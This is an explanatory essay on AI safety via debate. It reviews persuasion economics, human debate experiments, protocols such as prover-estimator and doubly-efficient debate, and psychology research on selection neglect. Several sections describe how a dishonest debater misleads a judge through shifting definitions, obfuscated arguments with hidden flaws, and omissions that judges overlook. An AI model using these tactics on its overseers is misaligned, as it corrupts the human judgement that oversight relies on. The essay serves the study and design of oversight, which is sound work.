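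*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) treats the question more generally and shows that competition can also reduce the information revealed. In the paper's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug suits them or reveal nothing.

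| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The figures are the shares of all patients who buy from company 1 and company 2. Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by revealing nothing about its own drug, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed the facts about their own drugs than if neither did. If each company could also publish the facts about its rival's drug, it would want to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

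Gentzkow and Kamenica trace the difference to a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if, whatever the others have disclosed, each party could alone produce any more informative result that the parties could produce together. When it holds, competing parties never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Otherwise, competition reveals less than collusion under some preferences.

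Their analysis supports Irving and colleagues when the debaters have exactly opposed interests. If more information would shift the expected payoffs, one debater must gain from it, and the condition ensures that this debater can supply it alone. Disclosure can therefore stop only when nothing left out would change the expected payoffs. But the condition fails if each debater can provide only a fixed amount of evidence, as under a word limit, because the two together can then show more than either could alone.

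Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the parties act simultaneously, disclose at no cost and cannot hide each other's evidence among useless messages. If they take turns instead, each may keep quiet for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when verifiable information is costly to disclose, adding advocates can leave the decision maker worse off. In the laboratory, however, Wu and Ye found in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* that two competing senders who disclosed in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did.

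Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, look at what an opponent adds when the listener has time for only two arguments. Five equally important facts bear on a decision. Each favours one side or the other, and the right decision is the one that most of them favour. Glazer and Rubinstein work out how many mistakes the best possible rule would make across the 32 possible combinations of facts.

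| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 |
| Both present one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One presents an argument and the other replies | 3 |

An opponent who can reply helps a little, while one who has to speak at the same time is slightly worse than having no opponent. Even the best of these rules requires a listener who doesn't take the arguments at face value. For example, if the first debater cites fact 1, the second wins only by citing fact 2. A listener who hears a lone debater and accepts any two supporting arguments makes ten mistakes.

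Glazer and Rubinstein then briefly mention a format in which the listener always reaches the right verdict. The first debater names three facts and claims they favour their side. The second wins only by showing that one of the three does not. The listener checks at most one fact, fewer than in any of the other formats. As with the 1,024 switches, the first debater makes a claim that would settle the question if true, and the opponent chooses which part of it to test.

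### Whether people judge well enough

In all of these models, the judge can at least recognise a decisive point on seeing it. Irving and Askell argue that nobody can establish by theory alone that people can do this. They describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to correct their biases when someone points them out could reach better verdicts than they would unaided. A judge who readily accepts misleading evidence and resists correction could do worse, because the debaters' best strategy would be to exploit those weaknesses. This suggests that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they call this only an intuition and say it is unclear whether people are above it.

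Irving and Askell recommended experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge, and reported an informal trial of their own. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater had every reason to correct the misunderstanding, and could have done so easily, but didn't know about it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

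The 2018 proposal includes a way to detect a failing debate without knowing the right answer. The experimenters can ask the judge for an opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still reversing the judge's opinion when the debate ends, the verdict depends on who spoke last.

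## The view that the rules of the protocol decide how much selection matters

An opponent can correct a misleading selection only by finding the missing reply and fitting it into the debate. According to the third view, selection does harm when that reply is too long or too hard to find, and better rules can limit the harm. Much of the support for this view comes from a series of debates that went wrong.

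### The OpenAI debates of 2019

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe six months of experiments at OpenAI in which people stood in for AI debaters. Two debaters who understood some physics argued before a human judge who knew less. One honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. A typical question is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

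At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked. This didn't work reliably, even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They also got the debate to follow a misleading breakdown of the problem, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to spend the debate attacking this breakdown than when they could build their own case.

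Barnes and colleagues responded with a recursive format. In each round, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. The next round is about one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. They had not settled who should choose the objection, so they let the dishonest debater choose as a precaution.

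Narrowing the debate exposed a problem with ambiguity. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water once the air has gone, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could say that the phrase included the air when the honest debater questioned the overflow, and that it meant only the ice when the honest debater questioned the displacement.

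Asking for a definition can settle the meaning of one phrase, but "displacement" and "weight" also had several reasonable meanings here, and nobody can define every term in 250 characters. The judge can't penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, an experimenter can save a copy of a system at the moment it makes a claim, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask it whether "the iceberg" includes the air:

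- If the answer is no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow.
- If the answer is yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. A debater may put the same question to about ten copies of the opponent and show the judge whichever answer suits the debater best. This is also a form of selection, but it gives the debater no advantage if the copies all agree. One reader of the write-up worried that even honest debaters might disagree with their own copies if the question were obscure enough.

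Nobody can copy a person, so the experimenters needed substitutes. One was for the debaters to return to an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the questioner. Another, which they had not tried, was to give each debater a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question knowing only the earlier rounds. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped, based mostly on games they had played among themselves. More recent experiments with human debaters, such as those of Michael and colleagues, did not include it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination with people as an open task.

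### An obfuscated argument, step by step

Cross-examination exposes a debater who keeps changing position, but it doesn't help when the dishonest debater sticks to one position with a flaw that neither side can find. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the distances differed, and she couldn't say what was wrong with that argument.

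Prime numbers provide a clearer example, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also uses. A fast test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Both debaters run the test and learn that the number has factors, but the dishonest debater claims that it has none.

1. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Nine of these statements are true.
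2. The honest debater has to say which one is false. They have no idea, so they guess, and are right one time in ten.
3. The dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones and says the same about each. Even if the last guess was right, the honest debater has to guess again.
4. After six rounds, the chance that every guess was right is one in a million. It takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number. The judge tries dividing by it, finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for the dishonest debater.

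The reply that would win the debate exists, but neither debater can produce it. In this case the honest debater could explain the fast test to the judge instead. Most subjects have no such test, but a dishonest debater can build an argument of this kind for any false claim F. They pick a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. They then make two statements, that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Because F is false, exactly one of these statements is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but nobody knows which. The debater can split each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, one of them false.

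It is hard to give the judge a good rule for such cases. If an argument stands unless the opponent can point to a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, a dishonest debater can defeat a correct but complicated argument by insisting it has a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps will usually find nothing wrong with either the obfuscated argument or the correct one.

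However, the number of errors matters a great deal. Barnes and colleagues observe that when an honest debater has to choose at random between two halves of an argument, each choice loses about half of the remaining errors. Ten such choices narrow 1,024 statements to one. The honest debater has a 0.1% chance of ending on a false statement if only one is false, and a 25% chance if 256 are. Protocols that rely on sampling therefore work best on arguments that could be wrong only if many of their parts were wrong.

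### One branch for the whole tree

In a recursive debate, the human judge evaluates only a leaf, the small claim at the end of one branch. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in their head and the other as searching it for a flawed leaf. A sound leaf is evidence for the whole tree only if the opponent would have found a flawed leaf had there been one.

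Choosing a branch is therefore a much more drastic selection than choosing what to put in a 900-word transcript. For a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge has to read at least about 20 bits, and that choosing the bits at random would hardly lower this number. Their idealised debates come close to this minimum, so the verdict depends on who chooses those bits and whether they know where to look.

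### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to debate only questions that an honest debater can work through completely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, develops protocols of this kind. Suppose answering a question means following a set of instructions for a million steps. Alice says the answer is yes, and Bob says it is no. In the simplest version, Alice states what the work looks like at the halfway point. Bob, who has done the work himself, picks the first half if her state is wrong and the second half if it is right. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after about 20 rounds the judge checks whether one state follows from the one before it.

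The full protocols also allow for human judgements that vary at random. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task. The honest debater wins with significantly higher probability, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

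Bob's selection does no harm here because he always knows where the mistake is. But the debaters must be able to spell out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a program, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The work also grows with the size of the full tree. If each claim divides into 99 sub-claims at each of five levels, the debaters have about 9.5 billion leaves to work through, even though a human needs to judge only one.

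### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a way to keep the recursion without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Each round starts with a claim to which Bob, the estimator, has already given a probability. Alice, the prover, breaks it into sub-claims, and Bob only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
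2. She divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including the chances of their being false together.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the original claim, which may differ from the one Bob gave before. If Alice named the direction of the difference correctly, she gains in proportion to its size. If she got it wrong, she loses by the same measure. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
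5. Alice chooses a sub-claim for the next round, in which the stakes are higher.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the probabilities for the sub-claims.

Under these rules the prime-number trick fails. Alice says that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one does, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and her whole claim a 0% chance. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. The statement she chooses for the next round is probably true, in which case Bob's 90% is 10 percentage points too low. If she then divides that range into ten, his new figures will probably be wrong by about one point. To gain more, she would have to find a statement about which he was badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

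The protocol has two guarantees. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is stable. An honest Bob can win, on average over many questions, against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. In the proof of the second guarantee, Bob may use more computing power than Alice, by an amount that includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 64 with two sub-claims and about a billion with ten, so the second guarantee is practical only if each claim divides into a few sub-claims.

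To see why Alice's argument has to be stable, suppose that the number really is prime. Alice truthfully says that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob gives the same answers as before, 90% for each statement and zero for the claim as a whole. He is now completely wrong about the claim but off by only 10 percentage points on each statement, so Alice gains little by correcting any one of them. Raising the stakes tenfold each round would make up for this, but the more steeply the stakes rise, the smaller an honest Alice's guaranteed winning margin. With five levels of sub-claims, that margin is about 1/4,000 of the final stake if the stakes rise fourfold each round, and one millionth if they rise tenfold.

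The stakes rise by a factor of ρ (rho), which also measures stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, regardless of which errors occur together.

When all ten sub-claims have to be true, ρ is 10, because a single error placed at random always overturns the conclusion but gives each sub-claim only a 10% chance of being wrong. The lamp with four switches in series has a ρ of 4, and a program that is secure only if a thousand conditions hold has a ρ of 1,000. By contrast, suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4 whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

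An early version of the paper used a mistaken definition, which invalidated the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by limiting how far each sub-claim's own probability can change.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, an honest Alice can lose. The designers accept this because they think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. But this excludes many claims, including the claim that a large program is secure, as it is usually stated. The designers suggest supporting such claims with overlapping tests, so that no single test decides the matter. The protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might still define the same term differently in different sub-claims.

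### Letting chance choose the branch

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol from October 2026 for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, a lottery picks the next sub-claim, with odds that depend only on the structure of the argument.

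Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers supported the claim, a single error could make the claim false, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of picking it. The rules let him reject an argument that a single error could overturn.

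The chance of still following an error falls by the same factor at each further level. The table assumes 99 sub-claims per claim and a one in four chance at each level.

| Levels | Leaves in the whole tree | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 25% | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 6% | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 4 | about 96 million | 0.4% | 766 |

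These worst-case chances hold for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is only an average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

The number of debates cannot be much smaller than this. The designers prove that if every argument for a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to catch errors reliably. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can ask people questions but cannot inspect how those people reach their answers.

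The lottery removes the debaters' control over which branch the judge sees, but Alice still draws up the list of sub-claims. If she leaves out the papers that disagree with her, sampling from her list won't reveal the omission. The protocol deals with this by assuming people can easily tell whether a proposed list would settle the question, but in many real disputes, people find it hardest to agree on what belongs on the list.

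If random checks are enough, a second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a single AI system must convince a checker. These protocols work when a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the result. If that fraction is 1%, the checker needs on the order of a hundred human judgements, however many the full task involves.

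Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes mistakes that people make independently, but not those that nearly everyone makes.

### When the human is wrong

Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to deal with mistakes of that kind in a 2025 post for UK AISI, as the AI Security Institute is known. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The rules then give the opponent the benefit of the doubt:

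- Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, marks a set of questions. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of all questions.
- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a human, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set. For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark 100. An argument that depends on one human judgement always fails, because Bob marks that question. If Alice needs a majority of 300 judgements, and all 300 would go her way without errors, Bob can reverse 100 and she still wins by 200 to 100, but with only 150 judgements she would lose by 100 to 50.

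The fraction of questions that people answer correctly depends on how often each question comes up. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters would lead them to. Suppose people answer 99% of a million ordinary questions correctly, and the 10,000 they get wrong all concern one confusing subject. Debaters who discover this can steer every debate towards that subject. People will then answer wrongly every time, even though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

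Experimenters could instead measure ε on the debaters' own questions, since they can observe what trained debaters ask. But they would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about questions chosen by systems that benefit when people are wrong. Irving acknowledges that the limit on errors remains an assumption whichever set of questions they use.

Bob's set is also difficult to write down, because it has to cover every question that might come up. Irving addresses this by borrowing from cross-examination. The experimenters save a copy of Bob at the start, whom Irving calls Cliff, and ask Cliff about each question as it arises, resetting him each time. They test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and it is unclear what the method would guarantee if the debaters had limited computing power.

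In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers, which gives some idea of the error rate if the distribution of questions is known. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it a little. He admitted that this isn't ideal. It finds the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, but people's actual error rate might be higher.

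Dai also objected that hardly any argument might survive. He replaced the human with an imaginary device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and Bob may overwrite the device's answers for a fraction ε of all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove her case without the device.

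Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses his set after hearing the question. He does in the version with Cliff, because the experimenters make the copy after the debate has its question. Measuring ε only over questions relevant to the debate would stop Bob from overwriting all of them. But people may well make more mistakes on one difficult subject than on questions in general, so the assumption about their error rate would be harder to defend.

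### How errors spread in recursive oversight

Recursive oversight builds a large judgement out of many small ones, so its accuracy depends on whether mistakes in the small ones cancel or compound. Suppose each claim in a tree rests on three sub-claims, every claim is true, and a person misjudges 5% of the leaves, the claims at the bottom of the tree. The table shows the chance of a wrong conclusion if someone reads the whole tree.

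| Levels | All three sub-claims needed, separate errors | Two of three needed, separate errors | Either rule, all leaves misjudged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | under 0.00001% | 5% |

Independent errors add up when a conclusion needs all of its parts to be right, but they have almost no effect when it needs only a majority. Taking a majority gives no protection if the same misunderstanding affects every leaf.

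In a debate the judge sees only one leaf. If that leaf is picked at random, the judge will be wrong about 5% of the time. If a dishonest debater picks it and can predict the judge's mistakes, the verdict will be wrong about 75% of the time, because that is the chance that the judge would misjudge at least one of the 27 leaves at the third level.

In 2025, UK AISI sketched a safety case for a developer relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the system would be an AI that does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The sketch's standard of correctness is a search of the whole tree of arguments by simulated human judges, which would take too much computation to run. The developer would have to show that debate gives the same answers as a slightly altered version of this search, and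 that the altered search still gives mostly true answers.

The sketch focuses on systematic human errors because random ones are expected to average out over training. It describes obtaining good enough human judgements as likely to be among the hardest parts of the case. The space for evidence of stability, the claim that slight alterations do no harm, is left blank because it was not yet clear what evidence to offer. If the claim fails, the hope is that the system will at least give no answer, which would make it less useful but still safe.

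*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, makes the problem of shared errors look more serious. It considers how people might combine many pieces of AI-generated research into one judgement about whether a new system is safe. In its example, ten papers each provide evidence that the system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper doubles the odds of that and the papers are independent, the odds improve about a thousandfold. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the true improvement may be little more than twofold, even if every paper is correct on its own terms.

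Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, don't satisfactorily handle safety assessments that combine evidence from many papers. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the truth of the parts settles the truth of the whole. In a safety assessment the parts are probabilities, and combining them requires knowing how they depend on one another. Papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing them in pairs could miss the dependence. An AI system could pick a few key papers to make the task manageable, but people would then have to trust its choice.

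Experiments could test whether human judgements are stable enough for these protocols. In its research agenda, UK AISI proposes making small changes to the inputs of oversight protocols in trials with people, and lists this among the questions on which it knew of no prior work. It also calls for a first test of prover-estimator debate with human participants. One small change would be to replace the sub-claim that the judge sees with another from the same argument. How often the verdict changed would then show how much it depended on the choice of branch.

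## Do people allow for arguments they have not been shown?

How far a selection of arguments misleads a judge depends on how much the judge allows for the missing arguments. A judge who reads a strong case for one answer, but assumes there is probably something to say for the other, will move only part of the way towards the first. A judge who treats the arguments shown as a fair sample of the whole argument pool will move too far, an error that researchers call selection neglect. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model always makes this error, while the wary buyers in Milgrom and Roberts's theory never do. Psychologists and economists have tested whether real people make it, though with legal summaries, hidden numbers and advertisements rather than AI debates.

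### One side of a legal dispute

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short summaries of six legal cases. In one case, a store manager told a visiting union representative to see employees in a back room during their breaks, as the union contract allowed. The representative refused, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store had let him talk to employees on the shop floor for three years and only wanted to intimidate him. The store's side relied on the contract.

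Some of the students read both sides' arguments and voted, like jurors. The others read one side's arguments or none, and estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. Brenner and colleagues made it as easy as they could to allow for the missing side. They told the students repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and that the side each student read was chosen at random. The arguments added no facts to the background summary, which everyone read, and a reader could easily have guessed most of what the other side would say.

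Students who read different sides gave different estimates, so they had not allowed fully for the side they didn't read. The difference was larger in a second experiment, in which 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on videotape for nearly four minutes a side.

| Average estimate of votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Saw plaintiff's side only | Saw both sides | Saw defendant's side only |
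|---|---|---|---|
| Written summaries | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Videotaped speeches | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. In the written version, those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes against 11.1), so they were more confident despite having less information. Their estimates were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues explain that people's confidence depends mainly on how consistent the evidence is, and one side's case is usually more consistent than both sides' cases together.

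The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. Across the six cases, it correlated at −0.75 with the difference in persuasiveness between the two sides. Six cases are too few for the exact figure to be very reliable, but the pattern makes sense, because selection can do little to change anyone's mind when one side is plainly stronger. Developers want debate mainly for difficult questions, where both answers may look plausible to the judge.

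A judge in a consultancy is in much the same position as the students who read one side, except that the students were predicting other people's votes, not deciding who was right, and they couldn't question the lawyers. A judge in a debate hears from both sides, and the missing arguments are those that neither debater had the space or wish to make. Ignoring these arguments does less harm if the omissions on the two sides roughly balance, but these experiments could not test that.

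### Hidden numbers

Legal cases leave some doubt about what the correct estimate would have been. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed this doubt by using numbers instead of arguments. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number that agreed with this guess, adding contrary ones only when needed to reach a minimum of three. The participants knew this rule, had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start, and earned more for accurate estimates.

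In one task, participants saw a 150 and generally guessed that the average was above 100. The source then showed them 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, both of which had to be below 100, so their expected value was 70 each. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110.

Someone who forgot about the missing numbers would average the four visible ones and answer 130. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers and two 70s, and their estimates averaged 109.8. The 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers gave estimates that averaged 119.4, almost halfway from the control group's average to 130.

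Enke scores each estimate from 0 (correct) to 1 (complete neglect of the missing numbers). The average over all eight tasks was 0.49, but few people consistently corrected halfway. About half of the participants followed a recognisable method, and 87% of these either corrected exactly for the missing numbers or ignored them. If debate judges divide in the same way, two equally careful judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript, and the flip rate would depend on who was judging as well as on the arguments shown.

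Poor arithmetic didn't cause the neglect. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of numbers that were all above or all below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. He also ran a version in which the computer hid four of eight numbers at random. This removed the selection bias, so participants only had to remember that the hidden numbers would average 100, but they neglected them about as much as before.

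In another comparison, every missing number had to be a 70, and Enke varied only how hard the visible numbers were to average. Participants who saw 150, 104, 148 and 114 neglected the missing 70s more than those who saw four 130s. He concludes that the missing numbers often don't come to mind, especially when people have to concentrate on the visible ones. Following a technical argument is much harder than averaging four numbers, so debate judges may also overlook arguments they aren't shown. However, a debater has a reason to mention what the other side leaves out, and no one in this experiment had a reason to mention the missing numbers.

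### Silence from someone with a motive

Unlike the computer in Enke's experiment, the senders in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) had a reason to influence what others believed. Each sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they had repeated feedback, whereas the buyers in Milgrom and Roberts's theory were sceptical enough.

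Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and sellers stay silent when it is 1 or 2. The average quality of the undisclosed products is then 1.5, but a buyer who draws no conclusion from silence expects 3. As long as buyers think this way, a seller whose product is a 2 gains by staying silent and never discloses its quality.

The senders in the experiment predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. AI debaters could likewise learn in training which omissions judges tend to overlook. A missing argument is also easier to overlook than a missing quality rating, because the judge doesn't know there was anything in particular to disclose.

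### Knowing the selection rule

People do much better when they know exactly how the evidence was selected and the correction is simple. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, replacing each one before drawing the next. It showed every red ball it drew, but showed each blue ball with a probability of only 10%. After each round, the participant guessed how many red balls were in the urn.

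This filter greatly inflates the visible share of red balls. In an urn with 10% red balls, the computer shows red at a rate of 0.1 per draw and blue at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so about 53% of the visible balls are red. With 40% red balls the visible share is 87%, and with 60% it is 94%. Someone who assumed the visible balls were representative would, given enough draws, choose 60% for every urn. The computer never hides a red ball, so a person who knew the rule could estimate the true share by dividing the number of red balls by the number of draws.

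| What participants knew (62 people in each group) | How often they guessed 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The correct figure was about a third. Participants who knew the rule showed no sign of neglect, but a general warning that some draws were hidden hardly helped. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew from round to round, even when nearly every ball they had seen was red and they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking followed the naive method more consistently, so choosing more thoughtful judges might not solve the problem.

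A debate judge is between the first two groups. The judge knows that each debater will present whatever helps its own side, which is more than the second group knew. But the judge doesn't know how many arguments each side had to choose from, so cannot calculate the correction.

*Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found the same weakness in investors. Investment companies advertise their better funds. In the advertisements it examined, the median performance rank of the advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

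If a company runs 20 funds and their results are pure luck, the chance that at least one beats 90% of the market is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A result that would be impressive from a company with one fund is therefore almost no evidence of skill from a company with 20. Similarly, a persuasive argument is less impressive if best-of-N sampling picked it from many candidates. The professionals' failure is also a reason to doubt that expertise in a subject is enough to protect a judge, although nobody had challenged the advertisements they read.

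A later study, *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), found strong selection neglect in an investment game where participants could learn from the outcomes of other people's investments. The neglect was more severe when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, which makes the observable results look better than the average project is. This supports the prediction that selection does more harm as the selectors improve, although the other investors, unlike debaters, were not trying to persuade anyone.

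### Arguments in groups

Persuasive arguments theory, which Vinokur and Burnstein developed in papers of 1974 and 1977, describes how group discussion changes people's opinions. According to the theory, each member of a group knows only some of the available arguments. Discussion spreads these arguments, and members' opinions shift according to how many new and convincing ones they hear for each side. In *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) studied two properties of arguments that are central to the theory, validity (how acceptable an argument seems) and novelty.

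Suppose four people are considering a plan. Each knows two arguments for it that the others don't, and all four know the same argument against. Before the discussion, everyone's count is two to one in favour. Afterwards it is eight to one, and the whole group is more confident, though nobody has looked beyond what the group already knew. Whether the eight-to-one count is misleading depends on how well the group's arguments represent the full pool of arguments.

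The theory makes a more distinctive prediction about groups whose members disagree: discussion should bring the two camps closer together, since each hears points it had missed. If people mainly wanted to compare well with those on their own side, discussion should drive the camps apart. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which opposed subgroups moved much closer together. The effect was smaller on popular topics, as the theory predicts, since fewer of the arguments would be new. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that people who have heard one side do respond when they hear the other.

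A later test went against the theory. In *Silent minority (2017)*, participants read nine pieces of information about Donald Trump, six of them unfavourable, and then joined an online chat in which the researchers' confederates brought up either the same information or new information. New arguments were no more persuasive than familiar ones. Only participants with the minority opinion became more extreme, and only when the chat repeated what they had already read. Debate judges usually know little about a question at the start, so nearly every argument is new to them at first. The result is more relevant to later rounds, when a debater must choose between adding a point and repeating one.

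The number of arguments may also matter less than the theory suggests. In *15 reasons you should read this article!*, Catapano asked 249 people whether many or few arguments would be more persuasive, and 59% chose many. Older research mostly supported that answer, provided the arguments were good, but her recent work with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala challenges it.

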